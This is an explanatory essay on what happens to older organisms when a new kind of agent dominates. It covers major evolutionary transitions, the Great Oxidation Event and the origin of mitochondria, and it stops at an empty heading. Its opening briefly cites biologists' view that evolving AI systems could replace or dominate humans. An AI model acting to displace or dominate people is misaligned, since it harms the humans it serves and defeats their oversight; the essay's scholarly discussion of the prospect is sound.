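# When new kinds of agents arise, are older agents absorbed or wiped out?

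## The question and the biological ideas behind it

Several times in the history of life, a new kind of organism has spread so widely that it changed the prospects of everything already living. Some older organisms became working parts of the new one, some survived in places it did not reach, and others died out. The general question is what determines which of these outcomes occurs when a new kind of agent becomes dominant.

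Some lineages have been absorbed into other organisms, and others have died out. More than a billion years ago, a free-living bacterium came to live inside another microbe. Its descendants are the mitochondria, the structures that power the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Mitochondria still replicate and have their own genome, though Rainey (2023) calls them "in essence, subservient" to the cell. Other lineages have no living descendants. Every known cell today traces back to a single ancestor, the last universal common ancestor or LUCA, which *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* places at about 4.2 billion years ago. The same study infers that LUCA lived in an established ecosystem, where its metabolism would have supported other microbes. None of those neighbours has cellular descendants today, although a few of their genes may have been transferred into lineages that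 do. *Ancient horizontal gene transfer and the last common ancestors* suggests that many early and possibly exotic forms of life ended this way. Nobody knows why they died out, or whether LUCA's descendants played a part.

Some biologists now ask the same question about humans and AI. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry warned in a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that such systems could "replace or at least dominate humans". In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) examines the possibility that humans and AI instead become parts of one evolving unit.

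### Agents, and what can happen to them

An agent is anything that acts in ways that tend to keep itself or its kind going. A bacterium swimming toward food is an agent, as are a wolf, a honeybee colony, and any AI system that behaves this way. An agent need not be conscious or have a plan. A volcano can wipe out a species, but it is not an agent because it does nothing to keep volcanoes going.

An older agent can fare in several ways once a newcomer dominates. In absorption, it becomes a working part of a larger unit and loses some or all of its independence, as the ancestor of mitochondria did. In keeping, the newcomer maintains the older agent for use without making it part of itself, as people do with dairy herds. Older agents can also persist for a very long time in a refuge, which is a place or way of life that the newcomer does not take over. For example, microbes that oxygen kills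 still live in mud and animal guts. In elimination, the older agent's lineage leaves no living descendants. Sometimes the two simply coexist, with the newcomer thriving and the older agent carrying on where it always lived. Close relatives can also have different outcomes. One line of bacteria became mitochondria, while its relatives remained ordinary bacteria.

Whether an agent "survived" depends on what one counts as survival. The canine transmissible venereal tumour, for example, is a cancer that spreads from dog to dog as living cells. Rainey cites it as a lineage that began in an animal's tissues, escaped the controls of that animal's body, and has evolved by natural selection ever since. The original dog died long ago, but cells that carry its genes still divide today, so its genes have survived and so, in a sense, has its lineage. The lineage even has some autonomy, since it lives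 as a parasite in other dogs, but nothing doglike is left in it. The bacteria that became mitochondria have descendants in nearly every complex cell on Earth, but those descendants cannot live independently. The differences between these kinds of survival are easy to overlook when the older agent is a bacterium, because few people care what a bacterium has lost.

### Natural selection on parts and on wholes

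In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves.

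The list doesn't specify how traits are inherited, so they can be passed on through culture as well as genes. It also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

Natural selection does not require organisms. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, some of which the enzyme copied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the ingredients lasted 41 minutes, the original would double ten times and multiply about a thousandfold, while the mutant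 would double twenty and a half times and multiply nearly 1.5 million-fold. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

The requirements apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, so genes, cells and bodies can all meet them at once. Selection at one level can then work against selection at another. Lewontin's clearest example comes from *Aspergillus*, a mould. A mutant particle in the fluid of its cells suppresses the normal version and outmultiplies it, so the mutant becomes more common within each fungus. But a fungus with only the mutant particle dies, so selection among fungi works against the mutant, and both versions persist. The same conflict between levels occurs in tumours. Lewontin treated their growth as natural selection among cells, in which one cell type reproduces very fast and crowds out its neighbours, harming the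 body they all depend on.

Selection can act on wholes only if they vary, reproduce, pass on their differences and interact with their environment as units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the target of selection, which philosophers call an interactor, as an entity that interacts "as a cohesive whole" with its environment in a way that makes replication differential. A wolf fits this description because all its cells share the result when it catches a deer or fails to. Unrelated bacteria that happen to sit on the same rock don't share results in this way.

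The parts can still compete with one another inside the whole. If selection among wholes outweighs selection among the parts within each whole, the parts can evolve to serve the whole, even giving up their own reproduction. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, notes that the major steps up in biological organisation all seem to have involved mechanisms that restrain selection at the lower level, and he gives cancer as a clear example of a return to the lower level of organisation.

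### Major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the standard framework for such steps in 1995, in a book and a short article. In the article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), they saw no theoretical reason why lineages should grow more complex over time, yet animals and plants are plainly more complex than bacteria. They proposed that a small number of large transitions may account for the increase.

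What counts as one of these transitions has been disputed ever since, because the two biologists described them in two ways, which the philosopher Okasha separates in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. On the first description, a transition changes how organisms store and transmit information, so the genetic code and human language both count. On the second, things that once replicated independently can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defends keeping both and calls the double approach "a feature rather than a bug". Okasha would drop the first, arguing that it is unclear and that the remaining events are similar enough to share an explanation. The second, narrower description is the useful one for studying what happens to older agents, because it leaves out language, which changed a great deal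 but did not turn people into parts of a larger organism.

Biologists call the narrower kind of event a transition in individuality. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines it as a change in the hierarchical level at which natural selection operates on a population. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, offer a more practical test with two conditions. The members can replicate only as part of the larger unit, and conflict within the unit is slight enough that one can treat the whole as a single organism with a single interest. Many impressive forms of cooperation fail this test, as a selection of their verdicts shows.

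| Group | Members depend on the group to reproduce? | Negligible conflict inside it? | New individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they grow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes | No |
| Legumes and the bacteria in their roots | No | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No | No |

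The ants are hard to classify. They cultivate the fungus for food, which looks like keeping, but West and colleagues count the pair as a new individual because each partner now depends on the other. So keeping can gradually become absorption if it lasts long enough and neither side can leave. Experts also disagree about humans. Szathmáry still lists societies with language among the major transitions, but they fail both parts of the test of dependence and conflict.

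Okasha points out that intermediate degrees of cooperation may be stable, and that full transitions from group to organism may be rare and need special ecological conditions or luck. He therefore warns against assuming that cooperative groups are generally on their way to becoming organisms.

### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two types, fraternal and egalitarian. In a fraternal transition, close relatives join or stay together, like the cells of a body, which all descend from one fertilised egg. According to Szathmáry, they benefit at first from size alone and only later divide labour. An egalitarian transition unites unrelated partners that already do different things, like the two microbes that gave rise to the complex cell, and the benefit comes from combining their abilities.

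The distinction matters because the two types contain conflict by different means. Among relatives the key is kinship, and the reasoning goes back to a formula known as Hamilton's rule. Evolution can favour a costly act of help when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the one helped, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. For genetically identical cells *r* equals 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A skin cell that leaves no lasting descendants loses nothing by this arithmetic, provided that its work helps the body's eggs or sperm pass on the same genes.

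Between unrelated partners *r* is zero, so help has to benefit the helper in some other way. One way is through vertical transmission, in which a partner passes from parent to offspring and no newcomers arrive from outside. A bacterium that lives in an insect and can reach the next generation only through the insect's eggs does better when the insect has more young. Szathmáry sums up the requirement for egalitarian transitions as fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. "Egalitarian" refers only to this fairness. The partners can still be unequal in power, freedom and share of the genes, as mitochondria and their host cells are.

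### Those who join and those who stay outside

Research on major transitions mostly covers how the organisms that joined came together, what kept them from cheating one another, and what they gave up. According to Rainey, the lower-level units give up much of their autonomy and tie their reproduction to that of the collective. But most of the organisms alive at the time of any transition took no part in it. The terms of the merger explain what happened to the ancestor of mitochondria, but not what happened to the other microbes in the same water. The fate of those microbes depended on ordinary ecology, such as whether the new cells ate them, competed for their food or altered their surroundings.

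Organisms that stayed outside these transitions seem to have done well on the whole. Koonin stresses that the more complex organisms come to coexist with the simpler ones rather than replace them. Okasha observes that prokaryotes, the bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, are the most abundant forms of life on Earth, and that the vast majority of their lineages never went through a transition and persist in something close to their ancient form. This is good evidence that a new level of organisation need not eliminate the old one. It is weaker evidence about the risk to any particular lineage, because prokaryotes are so numerous and varied that they could flourish as a group while a great many of their branches disappeared. Such losses are hard to count because single cells leave few fossils.

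The Great Oxidation Event, the build-up of oxygen in the air more than two billion years ago, belongs entirely on the outsiders' side of this line. Bacteria that released oxygen as a waste product changed the chemistry of the planet, and other organisms had to cope with the result. No independent organisms fused into a new unit that reproduced as a whole, so it was an environmental change and not a transition in individuality. (Robin and colleagues proposed in 2021, as Okasha notes, that the definition of a major transition should take in effects on ecosystems. That would put more weight on events of this sort, but it would not turn them into mergers.)

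The dates do not support linking the rise of oxygen to the origin of mitochondria, even though mitochondria use oxygen to release energy. Mills (2022) dates the permanent oxygenation of the atmosphere above trace levels to 2.2 billion years ago, while large parts of the deep ocean stayed without oxygen until less than half a billion years ago. Estimates for the first cells with mitochondria consistently fall between those two changes and match neither. Mills argues that the partnership that produced mitochondria began between microbes living without oxygen, one of which fed on hydrogen that the other gave off.

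## Oxygen-producing bacteria and the life that oxygen poisoned

Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, produced the oxygen of the Great Oxidation Event. It began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, when nearly all other organisms lived without it. Oxygen poisons many microbes, but there is little evidence that it caused a mass extinction then, although many accounts say it killed most life on Earth.

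### How cells came to split water

The first photosynthetic microbes probably did not release oxygen. A photosynthetic cell uses light to move electrons from a raw material onto carbon dioxide, which it turns into sugars. The early microbes used substances that give up electrons easily. *Evolution of the structure and impact of Earth's biosphere* (Planavsky, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) lists dissolved iron, hydrogen and hydrogen sulphide, which came largely from volcanoes and hot springs on the sea floor. Microbes of this kind were probably the only organisms living on sunlight for hundreds of millions of years, but the supply of these substances and nutrients limited their growth.

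Water is far more plentiful, but it holds its electrons tightly. Cyanobacteria get them with two light-driven protein complexes, called photosystems, that work in series, as Gould, Garg and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adaptation to life on land at high O2*. The first takes electrons from water. The second uses more light to raise their energy, until the cell can use them to build sugar. The overall reaction is

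6CO₂ + 6H₂O + light → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂.

The sugar stays in the cell and most of the oxygen diffuses out.

Nobody knows when bacteria began producing oxygen. Published estimates collected by Planavsky and colleagues range from more than 3.8 billion years ago to 2.4–2.3 billion years ago. A later start isn't possible because oxygen was permanently entering the air by then. Planavsky and colleagues favour a start more than 3 billion years ago, partly because oxygen seems to have altered metals in old rocks. Critics reply that modern weathering in oxygen-rich air could have altered the same rocks.

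Genetic evidence has not settled when cyanobacteria began making oxygen. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* puts the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. Fournier, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *The Archean origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and extant cyanobacterial lineages*, also favour a date before 2.5 billion years ago for the common ancestor of living cyanobacteria. But they acknowledge that molecular clocks, which estimate ages from genetic differences between living species, often conflict because researchers choose different fossils and models. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, think cyanobacteria started making oxygen only shortly before it built up. They point out that some supposed cyanobacterial fossils, 3.5 billion years old, turned out to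 be mineral structures from hot vents, and that chemical traces in rocks 2.7 billion years old were contamination.

### How oxygen built up

If the early dates are right, cyanobacteria made oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated. Chemical sinks could explain the delay. Dissolved iron in the sea, hydrogen and methane in the air, and fresh minerals on land all react with oxygen and remove it. Oxygen can build up only once organisms produce it faster than new supplies of these substances can remove it.

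New evidence for a long delay comes from mineral specks trapped in zircons, which are durable crystals. *Crystals Indicate Early Earth Was a “Sponge” for Oxygen* (Metcalfe, 2026) reports a study in which these specks record oxygen from cyanobacteria reaching the Earth's mantle as early as 3.4 billion years ago. Trost and colleagues had earlier explained why such a long delay is puzzling. They cite a simple model in which photosynthesis could overwhelm the sinks within about 100,000 years, and they note that researchers have proposed many processes that might have slowed the rise of oxygen but haven't agreed on any of them. The zircons support an early start to oxygen production but don't explain why the sinks kept pace for a billion years.

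The evidence for the rise itself is much stronger. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists several independent signs of it in rocks about 2.4 billion years old. Rust-red sediments appeared on land. Grains of uraninite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, vanished from river sands. A pattern of sulphur isotopes that sunlight produces only when the air has almost no oxygen also disappeared. Models of that pattern put the earlier oxygen level at no more than about a hundred-thousandth of today's, and Trost and colleagues use a limit of a millionth.

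Estimates of how high oxygen then rose span a factor of about a hundred. In a new synthesis, the geochemists Haiyang Wang and Chao Li date the Great Oxidation Event to between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago and estimate that it raised oxygen to between 0.1% and 10% of today's level, according to SciTechDaily's *Earth’s Ancient Oceans May Have Fooled Scientists About the Rise of Oxygen* (2026). For the long period that followed, they favour 0.1% to 1%. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* instead reports about 10% of today's level, which would make oxygen about 2% of the air. Trost and colleagues also arrive at 2% and offer a biological reason. Cyanobacteria need nitrogen, and the enzyme that extracts it from the air stops working at about 2% oxygen, so cyanobacteria would have limited their own oxygen output.

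Wang and Li base their dates on a shortage of the isotope oxygen-17 in sulphate minerals, which take up some of their oxygen from the air. Older work often inferred oxygen levels in the air from the chemistry of the sea. Gough (2026) explains in *Earth's Atmosphere Took Three Deep Breaths of Oxygen* that the deep ocean gained oxygen long after the air did, so some familiar dates may be for the sea rather than the air. Wang and Li place a second rise in the air at 1.3 to 1.0 billion years ago. Gould and colleagues link oxygen's rise to modern levels with land plants, which spread around 450 million years ago.

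Some of the organisms that oxygen could poison may have helped keep it in the air. SciTechDaily's *2 Billion-Year-Old Rocks Reveal How Life Helped Stabilize Earth’s Atmosphere* (2026) reports a study of South African rocks in which Andrey Bekker and colleagues found signs of a self-reinforcing cycle. Oxygen increased the sulphate in the sea. Microbes used the sulphate to break down dead matter and released phosphorus, which fed more growth. More organic carbon was then buried, where it could not react with oxygen. The microbes that use sulphate in this way are mostly anaerobes, which live without oxygen.

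### Why oxygen harms anaerobes

An oxygen molecule readily accepts electrons one at a time, and anaerobic cells are full of molecules that carry single electrons. An important one is ferredoxin, a small protein that holds its electrons on a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms. Ferredoxin can pass an electron to oxygen, turning it into superoxide, a highly reactive molecule. Further reactions yield hydrogen peroxide. These products damage enzymes, and oxygen can also destroy exposed iron-sulphur clusters directly. But Trost and colleagues note that some clusters remain stable in oxygen, including eight in one protein complex in the mitochondria of mammals.

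Oxygen damages some anaerobic enzymes more severely. Pyruvate formate lyase, which many anaerobes use to process the products of sugar breakdown, carries a reactive unpaired electron on its protein chain. Oxygen reacts there and permanently cuts the chain.

In *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut*, Rose, Langford-Butler and colleagues (2026) tested which of these weaknesses matter by repairing them one after another. They worked with *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, a human gut bacterium that stopped growing when the gas mixture contained 0.5% oxygen (air contains 21%). Replacing ferredoxin with an iron-free carrier gave the bacterium an advantage over the normal strain at 0.5% and 1%, but it still could not grow at 2%. Adding an oxygen-tolerant enzyme from *E. coli* to do the work of pyruvate formate lyase let it grow well at 2%.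 The researchers then let a strain with both changes evolve at 3% oxygen. Every clone they sequenced had the same mutation in one gene, and removing that gene further improved growth. After more repairs, the bacterium could grow at 10%.

When the researchers exposed the unmodified bacterium to 3% oxygen, they recovered no adapted mutants. A single change does little when several parts of the metabolism fail together, which helps explain why some lineages have never adapted. In nature, however, bacteria can acquire working genes from one another, much as this one acquired a gene from *E. coli* in the laboratory.

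The experiment also shows why the uncertainty about ancient oxygen matters. Rose and colleagues describe 2% oxygen as a hundred times what the bacterium normally tolerates, so its limit is near 0.02%. That is roughly a thousandth of today's level, which is the lowest estimate for the air after the Great Oxidation Event. The highest estimate is a hundred times that limit. This is only one modern gut bacterium, however, and some ancient anaerobes may have been more sensitive. Oxygen can also poison anaerobes without killing them. According to *Shaping microbiology for 75 years*, most survive brief exposure to air or to low oxygen.

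### The disputed mass extinction

In *Oxygen* (2002), the biochemist and science writer Nick Lane argues that no solid evidence supports the traditional story that oxygen wiped out most life when it arrived. The biochemist Christian de Duve summarised that story in his review of the book for *American Scientist* (2003). In his summary, oxygen led to "the extermination of most living forms", and a few rare organisms escaped the "oxygen holocaust" because they had acquired protection in time. Some of their descendants later came to use the gas for energy. Lane proposes instead that ultraviolet light had always split some water in the atmosphere and left a little oxygen behind, so life developed defences very early and was ready when the level rose. De Duve admitted that he had more or less taken the holocaust for granted. He thought readers would learn much from Lane's case, though they might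 wish for more from the other side.

Lane's complaint about the evidence still holds, but his alternative is open to doubt. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* estimates that oxygen levels at the Earth's surface were around one part in a trillion before life arose. It is unclear whether so little oxygen could have prepared most microbes for the higher levels that came later, unless some places had much more.

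The extinction claim still circulates. West (2022), in *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, ranks the extinction among the most disastrous events in the history of life, but offers no fossil or genetic evidence for it. He also claims that oxygen reached today's level or higher during the event, far above the other estimates, and describes the victims as "anaerobic animals", although animals appeared more than a billion years later. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, a review of extinctions in general, is more careful. It says that evidence of mass extinction among the microbes of that time "remains scant", but that one can reasonably infer mass mortality from the toxicity of oxygen.

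Bacteria can suffer mass mortality without mass extinction. If a species lost 999 of every 1,000 cells, the survivors could restore its numbers in ten doublings, given food and somewhere safe to live. A lineage disappears only when its last cells die, and anaerobes had plenty of places that oxygen did not reach.

We can conclude little from the lack of direct evidence, because an extinction of microbes would leave almost none. Palaeontologists recognise mass extinctions of animals by counting kinds of shells and bones, but microbial fossils are few and often look alike. Even the cyanobacteria that caused the event are missing from the fossil record of the time. The oldest fossils that Trost and colleagues accept as cyanobacteria are about 1.9 billion years old, half a billion years younger than the event. Ancient DNA does not help either. When Hahn, Farag and colleagues wrote *Microbial Diversity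 and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* (2022), the oldest DNA anyone had sequenced was 1.2 million years old, a two-thousandth of the necessary age.

Isotopes in rocks can show that microbes were using sulphur, for example, but not how many kinds did so. If fifty such lineages had died out and one had replaced them, the rocks might look much the same. The genomes of living species are no better for counting losses, because a lineage that died out completely has no descendants to sequence. We should therefore expect to find little evidence of the extinction even if it happened.

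Hahn and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in Zodletone spring in Oklahoma. Sulphide-rich water keeps the sediment at the spring's source free of oxygen, while air reaches the water above. The researchers sequenced DNA from both the sediment and the water above it and assembled it into genomes.

| | Oxygen-free sediment | Oxygen-exposed water |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequenced (billions of bases) | 281 | 323 |
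| Distinct genomes recovered | 516 | 114 |
| Phyla (major branches) | 64 | 27 |
| Families | 300 | 79 |

About two thirds of the sediment genomes belonged to families new to science or very rare in databases. Hahn and colleagues suggest that such lineages may once have thrived widely and then failed to adapt to oxygen. They also repeat the claim of a profound extinction, citing earlier work. Their comparison is consistent with a large loss of habitat, but it is weak evidence for extinction. Sediment and open water differ in much besides oxygen, including their sulphur chemistry, and databases may have few anaerobes partly because microbiologists have sampled their habitats less. The comparison can show which microbes oxygen may keep out of a place, but it cannot show how many oxygen wiped out because it covers only living lineages.

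### When bacteria began to use oxygen

Some microbes may have been able to use oxygen long before it was common, in which case its rise would have harmed them less. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*. As Khedkar explains in *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth’s Oxygen Boom*, they used the genes of about 1,000 modern species to infer which genes ancient bacteria carried. They trained a machine-learning model to predict from a modern bacterium's genes whether it uses oxygen, then applied the model to the inferred ancestors. To date the branches of the bacterial family tree, they assumed that oxygen-using branches were younger than the Great Oxidation Event unless other data strongly indicated otherwise.

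OIST's *Molecular clock analysis shows bacteria used oxygen long before widespread photosynthesis*, an account from the Okinawa institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the data placed at least three oxygen-using lineages before the Great Oxidation Event, the earliest by nearly 900 million years. One of these lineages led to the cyanobacteria. Philip Hugenholtz, a member of the team, told Khedkar that the discovery surprised the researchers. They suggest that the first oxygen users may have lived on traces from non-biological sources, such as water split by light, which is close to what Lane proposed.

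Trost and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about respiration. They searched 953 genomes for the genes that encode oxygen reductases, the enzymes that pass electrons to oxygen at the end of the respiratory chain, and marked the groups that have them on a dated tree built by another team. One family of these enzymes turned up in 41 separate groups of microbes, with an average age of 1.43 billion years, and only one of those groups was older than the event. A second family turned up in 33 groups, with an average age of 1.52 billion years, and two of those were older than the event. Trost and colleagues infer that each family arose once, after oxygen appeared, and then spread as microbes passed the genes between lineages.

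Their result, however, depends heavily on their starting assumption that no usable oxygen existed before the event, which leads them to explain the older groups as later recipients of the genes. The data are therefore consistent with a late origin but do not test it independently. Their criticism of rival work is stronger. When genes jump between distant lineages, a clock that assumes inheritance from parent to offspring makes those genes look too old, and they count about 124 such jumps in the first family. They also object that Davín and colleagues calibrated their tree on disputed chemical evidence of oxygen 3.2 billion years ago. Davín and colleagues' method is meant to allow for gene jumps, though, by comparing each gene's history with that of the species. Most other genetic studies also favour early dates. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*,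 for instance, cites work that places most families of oxygen-using proteins around 3.3 to 2.9 billion years ago.

The two sides disagree less about extinction than they appear to. Even Davín and colleagues infer that most phyla of bacteria began as anaerobes and started using oxygen only after the Great Oxidation Event. If so, the anaerobic ancestors of many living phyla survived the event, which is evidence against the view that only a few rare anaerobes did. Heavy losses are still possible, because phyla that died out completely are missing from the evolutionary tree.

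### A slow by-product

Oxygen took perhaps 300 million years to become a permanent part of the air, and then stayed well below today's level for most of the next two billion. Even a microbe dividing once a year would have gone through hundreds of millions of generations during the first rise. Oxygen could build up much faster locally. An anaerobe living beside cyanobacteria in sunlit shallows might have met harmful concentrations long before the air changed, while its relatives in deep mud were not exposed.

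Cyanobacteria harmed anaerobes as a by-product of feeding themselves. They did not eat the anaerobes or depend on their deaths, and they had to cope with oxygen too. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) argues that cyanobacteria were the first organisms to face large amounts of oxygen inside their own cells, and that they probably survived at first by using existing systems that happened to have antioxidant effects. Trost and colleagues think the dose was small, because oxygen leaks out of a cell faster than the cell makes it.

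Oxygen could also harm anaerobes without poisoning them, by removing chemicals they depended on. It reacts with dissolved iron, which many of the older photosynthetic microbes needed, and Hahn and colleagues note that it makes several sulphur compounds unstable. The iron users had competed with cyanobacteria for nutrients, so cyanobacteria probably benefited from their decline, but cyanobacteria would have released the same waste oxygen without that benefit.

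### Where anaerobes live now

Many lineages adapted to oxygen and came to depend on it, as most complex cells now do. Others stayed where oxygen did not reach. Planavsky and colleagues argue that the older kind of photosynthetic microbe remained a key part of marine life while much of the sea was low in oxygen.

New anaerobes also evolved. Anammox bacteria, which live on ammonium and nitrite and cannot grow in oxygen, arose about 2.1 billion years ago, according to *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria*. Oxygen was still rising then or had recently risen. Parts of anaerobic metabolism also survive in organisms that make oxygen. Gould and colleagues found that algae growing in ordinary air switch on genes for ferredoxin-based enzymes usually associated with life without oxygen. One alga, *Chlamydomonas*, does so mostly around nightfall and through the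 night, and the researchers think the enzymes help it handle surplus electrons as the light changes.

Animals later created a new refuge for anaerobes in their guts, though unlike deep mud, it lasts only while the host's tissues keep oxygen out. *Commensal resilience* describes how oxygen falls from 7–10% in the wall of the colon to about 0.4% in the space inside. The cells lining the colon maintain this difference by burning fatty acids, which uses up oxygen from the blood, and gut microbes consume some as well. During inflammation, the lining cells switch to a metabolism that needs less oxygen, so more oxygen leaks through. Strict anaerobes then decline, and bacteria that can use oxygen multiply.

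## How a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion

While cyanobacteria affected other microbes by changing the air and the sea, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion changed another cell from the inside, and its descendants still live in that cell's descendants. The merger produced the eukaryotic cell, the complex type found in animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms (together called eukaryotes). Hardly anyone doubts that the merger happened, but biologists still argue over how the two partners first benefited, how complex the host already was, and whether energy from mitochondria made complex life possible.

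### Evidence for two ancestors

Mitochondria still resemble bacteria. They carry their own DNA, make some of their own proteins with bacterial-type ribosomes, and multiply by splitting in two. In the mid-1980s, comparisons of ribosomal RNA placed them with the alphaproteobacteria, a large group that includes free-living bacteria in soil and seawater as well as animal parasites.

The host is harder to identify, because its whole cell has changed so much. The best early clue was the machinery that copies and reads DNA, which in eukaryotes resembles that of archaea. Archaea are single cells without a nucleus, like bacteria, but belong to a separate, very old branch of life. In 2015, researchers found a much closer match in Atlantic mud near a field of hot vents called Loki's Castle. *Asgard archaea*, a review of the group named after that find, reports that DNA from the mud contained genes for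 many proteins previously thought unique to eukaryotes, including some that reshape membranes.

In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026), Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues searched for the ancestors of eukaryotic proteins in 47,545 complete genomes of bacteria and archaea, plus 63 Asgard genomes. For each family of proteins, they calculated how strongly the data supported each group of microbes as its closest relative. In the 4,290 families with a clear enough signal, Asgard archaea received half of the statistical support. Alphaproteobacteria contributed much less, mainly proteins for respiration and for building the iron-sulphur clusters that many enzymes need.

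Some of the evidence doesn't fit a simple merger of two partners. Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from different lipids, and eukaryotes use the bacterial kind, so an archaeal host must have changed its membranes. Many eukaryotic genes also seem to come from bacteria other than the mitochondrial ancestor. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) searched for these additional donors in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España counts three major ones, and IRB Barcelona, where part of the team works, adds that giant viruses may have carried some of the genes between cells.

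In *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association*, Forterre (2025) questions the host's place in the family tree. Other researchers usually name the Hodarchaeales, an order of Asgard archaea, as the closest relatives of eukaryotes, but he found that only a minority of single-gene trees put the two side by side. He suspects that the two lineages lived close together and swapped many genes. His objection concerns only the host, not the bacterial origin of mitochondria.

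### From neighbour to organelle

No living organism preserves a halfway stage, so biologists reconstruct the steps from living relatives and from genes left from the merger. Several steps probably overlapped.

The partnership may have begun with one microbe consuming another's waste hydrogen. In mud without oxygen, many microbes live by fermentation, which releases hydrogen. If the hydrogen builds up, fermentation stops yielding energy, so a fermenter does better beside a microbe that consumes hydrogen, and the consumer gets a steady supply. *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface* describes a laboratory-grown Asgard archaeon that breaks down amino acids, releases hydrogen and depends on partners in this way. At this stage the partners are still separate organisms, and either could do as well with a different partner of the same kind.

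The bacterium then got inside its host. *Peculiar morphology of Asgard archaeal cells close to the prokaryote-eukaryote boundary* notes that two cultured Asgard archaea have long, often branching protrusions, supported by filaments of a protein closely related to the actin in our cells. A host with such protrusions could have gradually grown around a neighbouring bacterium and enclosed it. Alternatively, the host may have swallowed the bacterium as food and failed to digest it, or the bacterium may have forced its way in.

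Once inside, the bacterium began to lose genes to its host. When a symbiont dies and bursts, its DNA spills into the host cell, and some pieces end up in the host's chromosomes. Genes move mostly from symbiont to host because a host with many symbionts survives the death of one, but symbionts seldom survive the death of their host. Oborník (2022) stresses in *Organellar Evolution* that the transfer has never ended, and that even related species differ in which genes have moved.

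A gene that moved to the host's genome was no use to the symbiont at first, because the host made the protein outside the symbiont. This changed when a system for importing proteins evolved. Most mitochondrial proteins are now made with a short sequence that marks them for import. Protein complexes in the two mitochondrial membranes recognise this sequence and thread the protein through, and an enzyme inside cuts the sequence off. Once the host could deliver a protein, the symbiont no longer needed its own gene for it, so a mutation that destroyed that gene did no harm. After losing enough genes this way, the symbiont could no longer live outside the host.

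The host also needed a way to get energy out of the bacterium. Cells carry energy in a small molecule called ATP, and a free-living bacterium gains nothing by releasing it. Mitochondria have a carrier protein in their inner membrane that exports one ATP for each molecule of ADP, the spent form, that it imports. The carrier's gene is in the nucleus, which holds the cell's main DNA, and belongs to a family that bacteria generally lack, so the carrier appears to have come from the host.

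Finally, mitochondria came to pass from each cell to its daughters, and this vertical transmission tied their fortunes to the host's.

The human mitochondrial genome has only 37 genes left. Of these, 24 make RNA for assembling proteins, and the other 13 code for proteins that form part of the machinery of respiration. The table compares this genome with those of two free-living alphaproteobacteria, the freshwater *Caulobacter crescentus* and the marine *Pelagibacter ubique*, which has one of the smallest genomes of any free-living cell.

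| | DNA (base pairs) | Genes for proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Human mitochondrion | 16,569 | 13 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | about 1.3 million | about 1,350 |
| *Caulobacter crescentus* | about 4 million | about 3,700 |

Even compared with *Pelagibacter*, the mitochondrion has kept few protein genes, only about 1% as many. Yet a human mitochondrion uses more than a thousand kinds of protein. The host makes nearly all of them, and Oborník points out that a substantial part of them did not come from the mitochondrial ancestor.

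It is less clear why any genes stayed in the mitochondrion. Appler, Lingford and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen metabolism in descendants of the archaeal-eukaryotic ancestor*, mention two likely reasons. Some of the proteins these genes encode repel water so strongly that they tend to end up in the wrong membrane when the host makes them. Keeping the genes in the mitochondrion may also help the cell adjust respiration inside each one.

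### How a host became dependent, and how one escaped

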